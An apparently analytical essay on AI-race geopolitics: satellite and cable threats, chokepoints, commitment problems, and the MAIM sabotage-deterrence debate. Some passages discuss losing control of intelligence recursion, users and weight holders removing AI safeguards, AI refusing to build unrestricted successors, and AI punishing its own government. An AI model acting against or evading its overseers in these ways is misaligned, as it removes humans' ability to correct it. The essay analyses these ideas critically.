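*Russian Nuclear Weapons in Space?* (Schneider and Süß, 2025) describes what a much smaller weapon could do today. Gamma rays would destroy satellites within about 80 kilometres. An American government study suggests that radiation from an explosion of 10 to 20 kilotons in low orbit would immediately affect 5% to 10% of all satellites, or roughly 860 to 1,720 at the current count. Others would fail later, because the radiation could last for months or years. The American government assumes that low orbit would be unusable for a year, and some experts think that is optimistic. American military satellites have protection against radiation and electromagnetic pulses, but commercial ones have little or none, since protection against the pulse alone adds an estimated 5% to 10% to a satellite's price.

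In February 2024 Mike Turner, then chair of the US House intelligence committee, warned publicly of a new Russian military capability. The Biden administration later said that Russia was developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon to place in orbit, and the Space Force was still saying so in July 2026. The satellite under most suspicion is Cosmos 2553, which Russia launched in February 2022 into an orbit that active satellites rarely use. Russia says it tests how materials and electronics withstand radiation. American officials say the radiation there is too low to justify such tests. The Jerusalem Post reported that they do not think Cosmos 2553 is itself a weapon, and that by 2025 it was tumbling and may have stopped working.

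Russia denies that it plans to put nuclear weapons in space, which the 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids. But in April 2024 it vetoed a United Nations resolution reaffirming that ban. The vote was 13 to 1, with China abstaining (Kuramitsu, 2024, *Russia Vetoes UN Resolution on Outer Space Treaty*). The veto is suspicious but proves little about whether Russia plans such a weapon. Most of the public evidence comes from American officials, and nobody can tell by looking at a satellite whether it has a warhead inside.

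Russia would have a clear military use for such a weapon. In *Taking LEO Off the Board*, Stein (2026) reviewed articles in a Russian defence ministry journal and found serious concern about Starlink's role in Ukraine and about missile interceptors in orbit. One nuclear explosion could disable many satellites at once, while shooting down thousands one by one would be hopeless. Such an explosion could help Russia keep its second-strike capability if the United States built the huge constellation of interceptors that Pimpale imagines.

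The weapon is harder to use as a bargaining threat while Russia denies developing it, because Russia can't openly demand anything in return for not using it. Russia may still benefit if American leaders believe the weapon is real and become more cautious. Schneider and Süß think the programme fits Russia's habit of taking large risks to extract concessions from the West, particularly over Ukraine.

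### Who depends on satellites most

The United States has by far the most to lose in orbit. It launched 3,720 of the 4,526 payloads that reached orbit in 2025, according to Jonathan's Space Pages, and its armed forces rely on satellites to communicate, navigate and find targets around the world. Russia made only 17 launches that year, and Russian private military companies have bought satellite images from a Chinese firm to support operations in Ukraine.

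China falls in between, and its dependence is growing quickly. It had 1,506 payloads in orbit by mid-2026 and was aiming for 140 launches that year. It has started building two very large communications constellations in low orbit. Klein and Starling Daniels (2026) point out in *Countering Russian escalation in space* that China's economy and armed forces rely on space more than Russia's do. China might suspect that a Russian nuclear explosion in orbit was partly meant to weaken China.

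A threat to ruin low orbit therefore suits Russia much better than China, the main trailing state in AI. Each satellite China launches into low orbit makes the threat a little less useful to it. China can already jam signals or blind individual satellites with lasers, which would hurt the United States while leaving the orbit usable.

Klein and Starling Daniels also argue that Russia may accept damage to its own satellites more readily than Western governments expect, partly because its culture treats suffering as unifying. National culture is a weak basis for predicting a nuclear decision. Russia also has fewer satellites to lose, which is a better reason to take the threat seriously.

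An attacker could lose far more to retaliation than its own satellites. Schneider and Süß expect the United States to answer limited commercial damage with sanctions and cyberattacks. If the United States lost satellites it needed to detect a nuclear attack, it might respond with force on Earth, and they do not rule out limited use of nuclear weapons. A threat to attack satellites is therefore most believable from a state that already expects a catastrophic defeat.

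### Undersea cables

Undersea cables carry about 99% of the world's internet traffic. In October 2026 two senior Iranian security officials said Iran had plans to attack cables in the Gulf if the United States and Israel attacked it again, according to The Straits Times' *Iran has detailed plans to hit Gulf undersea cables if war resumes* (2026). One added that Iran would try to prevent repairs. A Revolutionary Guards official spoke of seven cables under the Strait of Hormuz, and another senior official threatened American-linked data centres and AI facilities across the Gulf. Iran clearly wants these warnings heard, and its state broadcaster, PressTV, publicised them in *Inside America's $2 trillion digital footprint in West Asia* (2026).

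Cutting the cables under the strait would do little damage worldwide, because less than 1% of international bandwidth passes through it. The Red Sea matters more, because its cables account for about 3% of international demand and roughly 10% of traffic between regions. Iran has not publicly said it plans to attack cables there, although its Houthi allies in Yemen could help it do so.

Gulf states would suffer most, and they have invested heavily in becoming centres for AI. Alex Vatanka of the Middle East Institute thinks Iran wants Gulf governments and American executives to press President Trump not to resume the war. Iran is threatening to harm these bystanders because they may have more influence in Washington than it does. The Gulf states can weaken the threat by building other routes over land, and Microsoft plans to spend more than $400 million on cables and land connections across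 the Middle East by 2030.

### Commons and chokepoints

Low orbit is a commons, meaning many states use it and none can easily shut out the others without damaging it for everyone. A chokepoint is a supply or route that one state controls. That state can cut off a single rival while still selling to everyone else, so it usually loses less by carrying out its threat than a state that damages low orbit. It can also promise to resume supplies if the rival gives way, whereas a state can't take back debris it has left in orbit.

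China has such a chokepoint in rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in things like powerful magnets, electric motors and chip-making equipment. It refines most of the world's supply. On October 9, 2025, China announced export controls on materials for lithium batteries, very hard industrial materials, and even foreign products containing traces of certain rare earths. Ten days earlier, the United States had announced a rule extending its export restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by companies already on its restricted list. The rule would have affected affiliates of the chipmaker Huawei. Trump responded to the Chinese controls by threatening an extra 100% tariff.

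Trump and Xi agreed a truce in South Korea on October 30:

| What China agreed to | What the United States agreed to |
|---|---|
| Suspend the October controls until November 10, 2026 | Suspend the 50% ownership rule for one year from November 10, 2025 |
| Issue general licences to export rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite for American users and their suppliers | Drop the planned 100% tariff |
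| Suspend some measures against American companies | Keep some existing tariffs on hold for another year |

The White House included the licences in its account of the deal, which Fortune (2025) summarised. The link between the two main suspensions is unusually clear because, as Kharon reports, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the American rule was on hold "in return for" the suspension of China's rare-earth licensing.

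China had made the United States, the leader in AI, delay a measure aimed partly at China's AI industry, but the gain was modest. The ownership rule was only a month old, and Trump had threatened the 100% tariff in response to China's controls, so both concessions mostly returned China to its position in September. The United States kept its main restrictions on advanced chips. According to the White House, China also eased some of its older mineral controls.

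Using a chokepoint encourages customers to find other suppliers. Bloomberg's *China's Year-Long Rare Earths Truce Offers Near-Term Relief* (2025) noted that the truce gave major economies more time to deal with China's dominance of the industry. Suppose that if China cut off supplies, the United States would lose 40 and China would lose 8, and that the threat is worth half the difference, or 16. If new mines and refineries halved the American loss to 20, the threat would be worth only 6. The threat loses value faster than the harm shrinks because China would still lose 8.

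But diversification can take a long time. After China restricted shipments to Japan during a dispute in 2010, Japan invested in an Australian producer and cut its dependence on Chinese rare earths from around 90% to around 60% over about a decade. In 2025, China could still use the same metals against the United States. Opening mines elsewhere is not enough, because most of the refining is also in China.

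### Taiwan's chip factories

Advanced chips are the most important chokepoint in AI. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's best ones, including those Nvidia designs for AI, and most of its advanced factories are in Taiwan. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. The United States has used its influence over these companies to restrict what China can buy, so the leader in AI holds the stronger position over the chip supply.

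China can't switch Taiwanese chip production on and off as it can its own rare-earth exports. It could stop shipments with a blockade or a war, but that would badly hurt its own electronics industry, which buys many ordinary chips from Taiwan. American export controls already limit China's access to the best AI chips, so it would lose less from a stoppage and has less reason to leave this shared supply alone.

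Stopping Taiwanese production would slow the growth of American computing power without removing the US lead. Chips already in American data centres would keep running, so the United States would start with far more computing power than China. China could narrow the gap with chips from its own factories, but only slowly. The threat to halt production would also weaken as TSMC expanded in Arizona, though replacing Taiwan's output would take years.

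### When these threats lose their force

Countries outside a dispute may turn against the state that makes the threat. China abstained on the 2024 resolution about nuclear weapons in space rather than voting against it with Russia, and Schneider and Süß see signs that China would support a wider diplomatic rejection of such weapons. China's own export controls of October 2025 applied worldwide, which gave countries outside the dispute a reason to pay for new suppliers.

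Bystanders may not object, though. Klein and Starling Daniels warn that China might not publicly condemn a Russian attack even if the debris threatened Chinese satellites. They expect China's reaction to depend heavily on what the war was about and who was winning.

The leader may also stop needing the resource, which would be a more lasting problem for the trailing state. Advanced AI could help the leader design magnets without rare earths or build replacement satellites cheaply. If the American loss from a rare-earth cut-off fell from 40 to 5 while China's stayed at 8, the threat would no longer improve China's terms. A leader with more than half of world output, as in Davidson's scenario, might be able to make nearly everything it needed at home or with allies.

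The leader may become more vulnerable before it reaches that point, because building data centres and robots takes large quantities of chips, magnets and electrical equipment. A trailing state's control over supplies is therefore likely to be most valuable during the build-out. But restricting supplies then would also give the leader a strong reason to use its new AI to find substitutes.

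## Whether a bargain outlasts the leverage that won it

A leading state may agree to share its AI wealth because it needs the trailing state's rare earths or fears sabotage. Once it can make its own rare-earth magnets and protect its data centres, it has less reason to keep sharing. A trailing state that foresees this will put little trust in the agreement, and may use its leverage before losing it.

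A bargain that may not outlast the leverage that won it poses a commitment problem. Fearon argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that because war is costly, there is always some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. But no court can make a state keep its word, so if the settlement depends on a promise that one side will later want to break, the other side may fight anyway.

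In Fearon's model, one state grows stronger after the first round of bargaining. In every round it proposes a division, and its rival accepts or goes to war. Once it is stronger, it demands as much as the rival will accept without fighting. The rival foresees this and attacks in the first round if it expects to lose a lot of power and the war would not be too damaging. It attacks to avoid the peace it would have to accept later, even if it does not fear an invasion and neither state has misjudged the other's strength or motives.

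German leaders reasoned partly like this in 1914, when they saw Russia's army growing. Russia might have wanted to promise never to press Austria-Hungary too hard in the Balkans, but the promise was not worth making because a stronger Russia would have been tempted to press harder anyway. Fearon thinks this made Germany more willing to risk war but did not cause the war by itself.

### What the leader can credibly offer

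Suppose the agreement in the AI example is worth 100 now and another 1,000 later, when AI is far more advanced, and that all the other payoffs grow tenfold too. With the power to spoil, the trailing state gets 32.5%, so if it kept that power it would get 32.5 now and 325 later, or 357.5 in total. If it loses the power in between, the leader will give it only 22.5% of the later amount, or 225.

The leader can try to make up the difference in advance. But even if it hands over the whole 100 now, the trailing state ends up with 325, which is 32.5 too little. The leader can only promise the rest, and the trailing state will have no way to collect it when it falls due.

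War follows only if attacking now is worth more to the trailing state than 325, the value of the leader's best offer. Suppose an attack would destroy the current 100 but preserve the trailing state's leverage, so that it could still bargain for 325 later. Even if the trailing state suffered no losses in the attack itself, attacking would be worth no more than that offer. But if the leader offered only the usual 32.5 now, the trailing state would expect 257.5 in total, and it would gain by attacking if its losses in the attack itself were below 67.5.

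The danger is greater if the trailing state would lose more than the power to spoil, for instance because the leader could also disarm its nuclear forces:

| Trailing state's later share | Later payoff | Leader's best credible offer | Attack pays if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22.5% | 225 | 325 | Never pays |
| 10% | 100 | 200 | 125 |
| Nothing | 0 | 100 | 225 |

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that several apparently different causes of war come down to large, rapid shifts in power. A slow decline is easier to manage, because the rising state can pay for each small shift out of what there is to divide at the time. In one version of the model, war settles the dispute for good and both states care about the future almost as much as the present. The declining state then attacks if:

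D × (1 − d) > d

Here D is how much the rising state's chance of winning is about to increase, and d is the fraction of the stakes that war would destroy. If war would destroy 20%, D has to be larger than 25 percentage points. If it would destroy half or more, no increase is large enough.

This is reassuring about an all-out nuclear war, which would probably destroy far more than half of what the two sides were fighting over. It is less reassuring about sabotage, which destroys much less. But sabotage rarely settles a dispute permanently, so a trailing state that used it might face the same problem again a year later.

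A state may also attack because keeping its leverage costs too much. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely would drive America to war or to "some form of dictatorial government". A trailing state that had to spend more every year to keep its missiles hidden from the leading state's AI might face a similar choice.

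### Promises of restraint

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it easily could. This promises less than an agreement to share the wealth. If rivals believed it, they would no longer have to fear the outcome in the bottom row of the table, but they would not get 32.5%.

Patell and Guest identify two obstacles to a lasting bargain. The power-shift problem is that a penalty large enough to restrain the United States today may be trivial once the country is far richer and more powerful. The type-shift problem is that a government's aims can change. A restrained president may have an aggressive successor, or may become more aggressive once dominance is within reach.

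The leader could make its promise more credible by arranging to lose something if it breaks it. For example, a president who publicly pledged to respect other countries' sovereignty would lose face at home and abroad by breaking the pledge. In Patell and Guest's model, this works only if the loss from breaking the pledge is at least as large as an aggressive government's gain from dominance. In the AI example, the leader could gain 225 by leaving the trailing state with nothing, and the loss of face is unlikely to be that large. A dominant country needs other countries less, and its voters may not punish a broken promise to an adversary if they benefit from it. The next president may also care less about the country's reputation.

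Congress could make it harder for presidents to use force by requiring them to consult it first. A 2014 bill would have required this for combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, or that the president expected to last that long. An attack with AI-designed weapons might involve no troops and be over in a day, so a law with that wording might not cover it.

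The leader could instead spend money to demonstrate good intentions, but this wouldn't distinguish a restrained leader from an aggressive one, because both would spend it. An aggressive leader has even more reason to avoid being attacked early, since it plans to exploit its dominance later. The spending could be a sunk cost, paid now, or an instalment cost, paid later, and research on making AI systems obey limits could count as either. In both cases the leader pays regardless of how it later behaves, so the spending gives it no reason to hold back once it is dominant. Even if the spending did reveal the leader's current intentions, those could change.

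Escrow would give the leader a material reason to keep its word, because it would lose money or other assets held by a third party if it broke its promise. Patell and Guest suggest keeping a large number of American AI chips in a country the United States doesn't control. American companies could use the chips remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. The chips could stay there indefinitely. If they were due back on a fixed date, the leader could wait until then to attack.

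The power-shift problem makes it hard to set a large enough deposit. The leader would gain 225 from dominance, more than twice the total available to divide today, so no deposit from the current surplus could outweigh that gain. The leader could add to the deposit as its economy grew, but that would be another promise it could break. A dominant leader might also take the assets back by force, unless the host destroyed them first. Escrow works somewhat better when the government changes, because an aggressive president would lose the same chips as a restrained one, but the aggressive president might think dominance was worth the loss.

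### Limits built into AI systems

Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantee" for a step that would make it impossible, or nearly impossible, for the leader to threaten its rivals' survival. If it worked, such a guarantee would hold even if the leader grew more powerful or a more aggressive president took office.

The most direct version would limit what the leader's AI can or will do. Developers already write model specifications, which set out how an AI system should behave, and train their systems to follow them. A specification could require the system to refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on LessWrong, calls an AI that would not help its own country disempower others "a strong antidote" to decisive strategic advantage. Special hardware might also stop chips from running AI with certain dangerous abilities,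 but developing it could take several years.

These limits have several weaknesses:

- Users often get AI systems to do things their developers tried to prevent, and anyone with a model's trained parameters can cheaply remove many of the safeguards.
- A rival would have to check both that the known systems have the limits and that no secret systems lack them, which could require inspections of much of the leader's computing power.
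- An AI that refuses to design weapons could still make scientific discoveries that people then turn into weapons.
- An AI could help build a successor without the limits.

The last weakness brings back both problems, because a more powerful leader or a new government could order a different system. To prevent that, each generation of AI would have to refuse to help build an unrestricted successor. Patell and Guest warn that this would itself be dangerous, because people might be unable to correct an AI whose goals turned out to be wrong.

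A related idea is to build weapons that can fire only after an enemy attack. These would reassure a rival only if they made up most of the leader's arsenal and neither side could fool their sensors. Weapons that switch off when they cross a border would be easier to check, because they only have to detect their own location.

### Why doubt about the leader's lead helps

All these measures look weak if a rival is certain that the United States will become dominant and use that position to destroy it. Real governments are much less certain. They may doubt that AI can bring such an advantage, that the United States will be the one to get it, or that the United States would want to destroy anyone.

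The trailing state in the earlier example attacks once it puts its chance of later destruction above 25%. If it is sure that the United States will become dominant, American promises have to convince it that the chance of a dominant America destroying it is below 25%. If it instead sees a 60% chance that dominance is possible, and a 60% chance that the United States would then achieve it, the chance of American dominance is 36%. It will then hold off as long as it puts the chance that a dominant America would destroy it below about 69%, and weak measures might be enough for that. The promises also may not have to last forever if the trailing state expects to catch up eventually.

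Other kinds of doubt make war more likely. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that states find it harder to agree on terms when they don't know each other's AI capabilities. In the Perry World House collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps sees the greatest danger in a long period of ambiguity before AGI arrives. Doubt about what the leader has already built can cause a miscalculation, even though a trailing state expects to lose less by waiting if it doubts that AI will ever bring dominance. More openness about capabilities would help if it showed that the lead was modest, but it could provoke an attack if it showed that the lead was about to become decisive.

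### Sharing capability instead of benefits

The leader could avoid relying on promises by giving the trailing state the means to protect its own position. Fearon notes that in earlier centuries, European states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too, which gave the rivals less reason to attack. An AI leader could similarly share chips, trained models or research.

In the example, suppose the leader shares enough capability for the trailing state to keep bargaining for 32.5%. The trailing state then gets its full 357.5, and the leader gets 742.5. If the leader instead handed over the whole current 100, it would be left with 775. The leader therefore has reason to share capability only if its best payment would not prevent an attack, as in the lower rows of the table.

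Sharing can also create the same problem in reverse, because the leader must worry about how the trailing state will use its new strength. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands that Stalin wanted to help defend Leningrad, partly because it expected him to use them to demand more. The refusal led to a war that both sides had wanted to avoid.

Powell's analysis suggests sharing AI in small steps, because war becomes likely when a single concession shifts power a great deal. A leading state can do this with chips by delivering them in batches. A trained model is harder to share gradually, because whoever has a copy has all of it. A shared model could also leak to terrorists, and Fearon's chapter for Perry World House treats AI that helps small groups build biological weapons as a greater worry than conquest.

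Whatever the leader shares will also go out of date. If its AI is improving quickly, last year's model may do little to preserve the trailing state's position. The leader would have to keep sharing new models, so the trailing state would again depend on a promise.

### Punishing whoever breaks the agreement

Other countries could agree in advance to punish any state that broke an agreement on AI. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the Perry World House collection, suggests penalties ranging from tariffs and a cutoff of advanced chips to military threats in extreme cases. These penalties would work well against a state that depends on foreign chips and markets, but would be much weaker against a leader that no longer needed either.

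*Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (Manheim, 2026) proposes that the superintelligence itself could punish cheating, since it would not be weaker than the leader. States and companies would publicly agree that anyone who breaks a widely endorsed agreement on AI should lose more than they gained by breaking it. A future AI with roughly human values would learn of this and might refuse to reward its makers for cheating, or even punish them. A government tempted to cheat would therefore have to worry that its own AI would turn against it. The plan needs no new institutions, though states would still have to agree on the rules.

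The obvious objection is that a government would try to build an AI that obeyed it and ignored earlier agreements. Manheim replies that such an AI would be untrustworthy and therefore disastrous for its makers. This is unconvincing, because a government might trust an AI precisely because it obeys. An AI that could punish its own government would be beyond that government's control, which many people consider the greater danger. It would also have to judge which side broke the agreement first, when both had secret projects and accused each other of sabotage.

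Manheim claims only that the agreement would shift incentives at least marginally. In the example, a leader that promises 325 but hands over only 225 gains 100. If it thinks there is a one-in-five chance that its AI will punish it for cheating, the penalty has to be more than 500, or half the later surplus, for the expected penalty to exceed that gain.

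## The 2025 proposal to deter superintelligence by mutual sabotage

A trailing state that doubts the leader's promises may prefer to keep the power to stop the leader's AI projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a system of deterrence based on that power. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds, and this threat is meant to deter it from trying.

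### Why a rival would not wait

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that one state's bid for superintelligence threatens other states whether or not it can control the AI it builds. If the leading state keeps control, it may be able to find its rivals' submarines, shoot down their missiles and dictate terms. If it loses control, the AI endangers every country, including the leading state's allies. A rival therefore has a reason to stop the project even if it expects the leading state to lose control.

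Both dangers are greatest in an intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous research in which AI systems design their successors. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Ten thousand copies would do the work of about a million researchers, as far as the work can be split up. Even if the overall speed-up were only tenfold, a decade of AI progress would take a year. Hendrycks and colleagues think people would probably lose control of a recursion run at full speed, because today's safeguards are unreliable and nobody can safely rehearse the later stages.

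Governments might start one anyway, because officials who cannot accept losing the race might tolerate a 10% or greater risk of losing control. By comparison, before the first atomic test in 1945, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

Hendrycks and colleagues see little hope in a voluntary halt, because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it and no state could check that the others had stopped. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose this too, because satellites would see the project and China would not wait for it to finish.

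### The ladder, and how to keep it steady

They call MAIM the default because they think sabotaging an AI project is much easier than protecting one. A data centre above ground has no defence against hypersonic missiles. Building one underground could take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers or disloyal staff could still sabotage it. A rival could also attack during construction, or threaten something else the leading state values. States could start without a treaty, as long as they understood that any rival can disable a project it finds intolerable.

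The possible responses form a ladder of escalation:

| Rung | What a rival does |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Spies on developers' staff, communications and buildings |
| Covert sabotage | Steals a trained model or secretly degrades a training run |
| Overt cyberattack | Openly disables a data centre or its power supply |
| Physical attack | Strikes data centres or power plants |
| Broader hostilities | Attacks many data centres, or threatens things unrelated to AI |

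Hendrycks and colleagues consider physical attacks probably unnecessary. But a misunderstanding on a lower rung could still start a war, so they suggest several precautions:

- **Make the ladder known.** If each side knows what the other is prepared to do, neither will mistake a cyberattack on a data centre for the start of a wider war.
- **Build far from cities.** The superpowers put missile silos away from large populations, and remote data centres would similarly keep civilians out of the crossfire.
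- **Leave data centres exposed.** In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences so that each remained vulnerable to the other. AI powers could agree not to fortify their largest data centres.
- **Allow inspections.** Inspectors could distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre that runs chatbots. AI systems might eventually do the inspecting and report only whether a site complied, which would protect its secrets.
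- **Keep AI chips from rogue governments and terrorists.** Fear of sabotage may not restrain them.

The leading state would have to leave its data centres exposed, which is a large concession. In *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), a podcast interview, Hendrycks argued that American companies should not try to protect their secrets from a superpower. He said that doing so would take many years, that the companies would lose their Chinese researchers, and that the standoff would become less stable.

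RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend the opposite approach in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, because a rival has less reason to launch an attack that would achieve little.

Hendrycks and colleagues intend the standoff to be temporary. They hope that as AI makes countries richer, relations will improve enough for several states to supervise a slow recursion together and share what it produces.

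### What the proposal describes and what it recommends

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes frontier AI projects today as vulnerable to sabotage by powerful states. It forecasts that states will threaten such sabotage once they grasp what superintelligence could do, and it recommends precautions.

The abstract blurs the first two by calling MAIM the situation that AI superpowers are already in. In the interview, Hendrycks said the paper described where the world might be later, and that China was not currently talking about this. In a later RAND essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr agrees that neither government seems to think this way yet.

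In an appendix, *Superintelligence Strategy* denies that it advocates attacks on other countries' AI facilities and compares itself to Cold War analysis of nuclear deterrence. The denial is fair, since a state can prepare a threat in the hope of never using it. But the paper also urges states to improve their ability to disable AI projects by cyberattack, so it does much more than describe the situation states face.

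Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, complained that they could not tell whether MAIM was a prediction or a plan. A defender of MAIM conceded in the comments below their essay that the paper could have been clearer. Oscar Delaney later separated the two in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* and estimated how likely the prediction was to come true:

| Step in the prediction | Delaney's estimate |
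|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | 70% |
| If so, China takes action against American AI projects | 60% |
| If it does, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war | 60% |

Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that the threat or use of sabotage delays American AI by at least six months, according to IAPS. The inputs are one researcher's guesses, but they show that MAIM could fail at any of three points. How likely the prediction is to come true is also a separate question from whether governments should try to bring it about or prevent it.

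### Pre-emption instead of retaliation

MAIM's name deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. The two work differently:

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden act | A nuclear attack | A bid for AI dominance |
| When the other side responds | After the attack | Before the bid succeeds |
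| Aim of the response | To punish | To stop or delay the project |
| What a state risks by waiting | Little, if its weapons can survive an attack | Losing the ability to respond at all |

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, compares MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme and calls it pre-emption. Many of the attacks would be closer to preventive war, since the rival would be building something dangerous but not yet preparing to use it. Hendrycks and Khoja would answer that a recursion is itself an imminent threat.

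Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence work, such as a clear red line, certainty about who attacked, and weapons that survive a first strike. They find that MAIM fails four of them and may fail the other three. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that some of these conditions matter only for retaliation. Sabotage can make a training run fail whether or not the victim knows who was responsible, and the saboteur does not need weapons that survive a first strike, because it acts first. This argument removes two of the seven conditions, but a red line, a way of seeing when a rival crosses it and a reliable means of attack matter at least as much for pre-emption as for retaliation.

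Michael Mazarr's objection is harder to answer. He says that MAIM "inverts" the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first. Because each side's weapons could survive a first strike, a president who received an uncertain warning could wait. Under MAIM, a state that waits too long may find that its rival's AI can block any attack, so it has a reason to act early and on weak evidence, which can turn a crisis into a war. Hendrycks and Khoja say that their case rests on the features of AI and not on the nuclear comparison, but the pressure to act early comes from those same features.

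### Progress without a clear threshold

A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing problem", because the leader can advance in steps that are each too small to justify an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence recursion, in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation without human help, is a usable red line because a rival would clearly be justified in disrupting it. But the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to stop the development of superintelligence, doubts that there would be a clear moment when the line is crossed. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, points out that the help AI gives to researchers grows smoothly. A model built for ordinary programming will also be better at AI research, so a developer can approach a recursion without intending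 to.

Their other reply is that a red line does not have to be precise. American generals have suggested that the United States might answer a devastating cyberattack on its infrastructure with nuclear weapons. Nobody knows exactly how devastating the attack would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold.

A simple model helps to test this. Suppose the leader can automate its AI research in ten steps. It gains 10 points for each step it completes without sabotage, but sabotage would make it lose 45 points and end the project. It should take the next step if it thinks the chance of sabotage is below 10/55, or 18%. The trailing state has secretly chosen which step will trigger sabotage, and the leader thinks all ten are equally likely.

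| Next step | Chance of sabotage if the leader is sure there is a limit | Chance of sabotage if the leader began by thinking a bluff as likely as not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 5.6% |
| 5 | 17% | 6.3% |
| 6 | 20% | 6.7% |
| 10 | 100% | 9% |

A leader that is sure there is a limit stops after five steps without learning where it was, but one that suspects a bluff takes all ten, because each step that brings no response makes a bluff seem more likely. An ambiguous red line can therefore deter only if the leader already believes that the trailing state will act at some point. Russia and China have good reason to think the United States would respond to an attack on its power grid, but no state has yet shown that it would attack a rival for training an AI model.

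Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that early, mild sabotage could prove that the trailing state is not bluffing. In the model, one small attack at step three could convince the leader of this. But the leader has to recognise it as an attack. Training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, and Hendrycks and colleagues count this as an advantage because it hides the saboteur. Covert sabotage is the least likely to start a war, but the leader also learns the least from it about where the limit is. To send a clear message, the trailing state would have to attack openly or admit the sabotage in private.

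### Seeing what a rival is doing

Even a clear red line is useless if the trailing state can't tell when the leader crosses it. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold sets out four difficulties in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). First, chips and data centres are the easiest things to watch, but they can be a poor guide to progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which needed much less computing infrastructure than its American rivals, and senior American officials said they were surprised. Second, a breakthrough might come too quickly to detect. Third, it might come in any one of many separate laboratories. Fourth, spying can itself raise tensions, because an agent who can see how far a project has got can usually steal from it too.

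The trailing state might miss a real bid for dominance, or it might attack a harmless project, for instance after seeing a rival stockpile chips for an ordinary cloud service. Suppose there is a 5% chance in any year that the leader is secretly running a recursion. Suppose also that the trailing state's spies would detect it 90% of the time, but would raise a false alarm in 10% of the years when there was nothing to find. Over 1,000 such years, they would raise 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so about two in three alarms would be wrong.

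Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility is dangerous but blame the race to superintelligence, not MAIM. They argue that frightened states would spy on each other and consider attacks even without MAIM. States would be afraid either way, but a policy of responding to alarms also means responding to false ones. MAIM is safer than a plain policy of attack only if states first respond to an alarm by investigating or demanding an explanation. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, doubted that governments would stay so calm. They predicted that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

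Inspections would be a better way than spying to identify dangerous AI projects. Hendrycks and colleagues think that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI finds this circular, because a state cannot threaten to sabotage a dangerous project until it knows which project is dangerous, and it needs inspections to find out. It could instead threaten data centres in general, or targets that have nothing to do with AI, but demanding inspections that way would be much more aggressive.

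Hendrycks and Khoja respond only indirectly, saying that states won't rush into inspections without a strong reason and that mutual sabotage would provide one. That explains why both sides might want inspections, but not how one side could force them on the other. A state could at least start with what is already visible, by asking to inspect any site above a certain size. Epoch AI, for example, estimated the capacity of Huawei's Horinger site from satellite images.

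MIRI goes further and proposes moving the red line to the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Rivals could detect either much earlier and more reliably than a recursion. But the leader would have to give up many useful applications of AI along with the dangerous ones, so rivals would need a stronger threat or a larger payment to make it agree. The line would also have to keep moving, since developers can build more capable AI with the same chips every year.

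### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI developers should use perplexity, a number that could serve as a threshold, to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the stage at which it learns from an enormous body of writing. A perplexity of 2 means that predicting the next fragment of text is, on average, as hard as guessing between two equally likely options. Developers usually track the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and a lower loss means better predictions.

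Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and no company would cross a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring how AI behaves. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed the idea of agreed limits eight days later. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they want safeguards in place before each step up.

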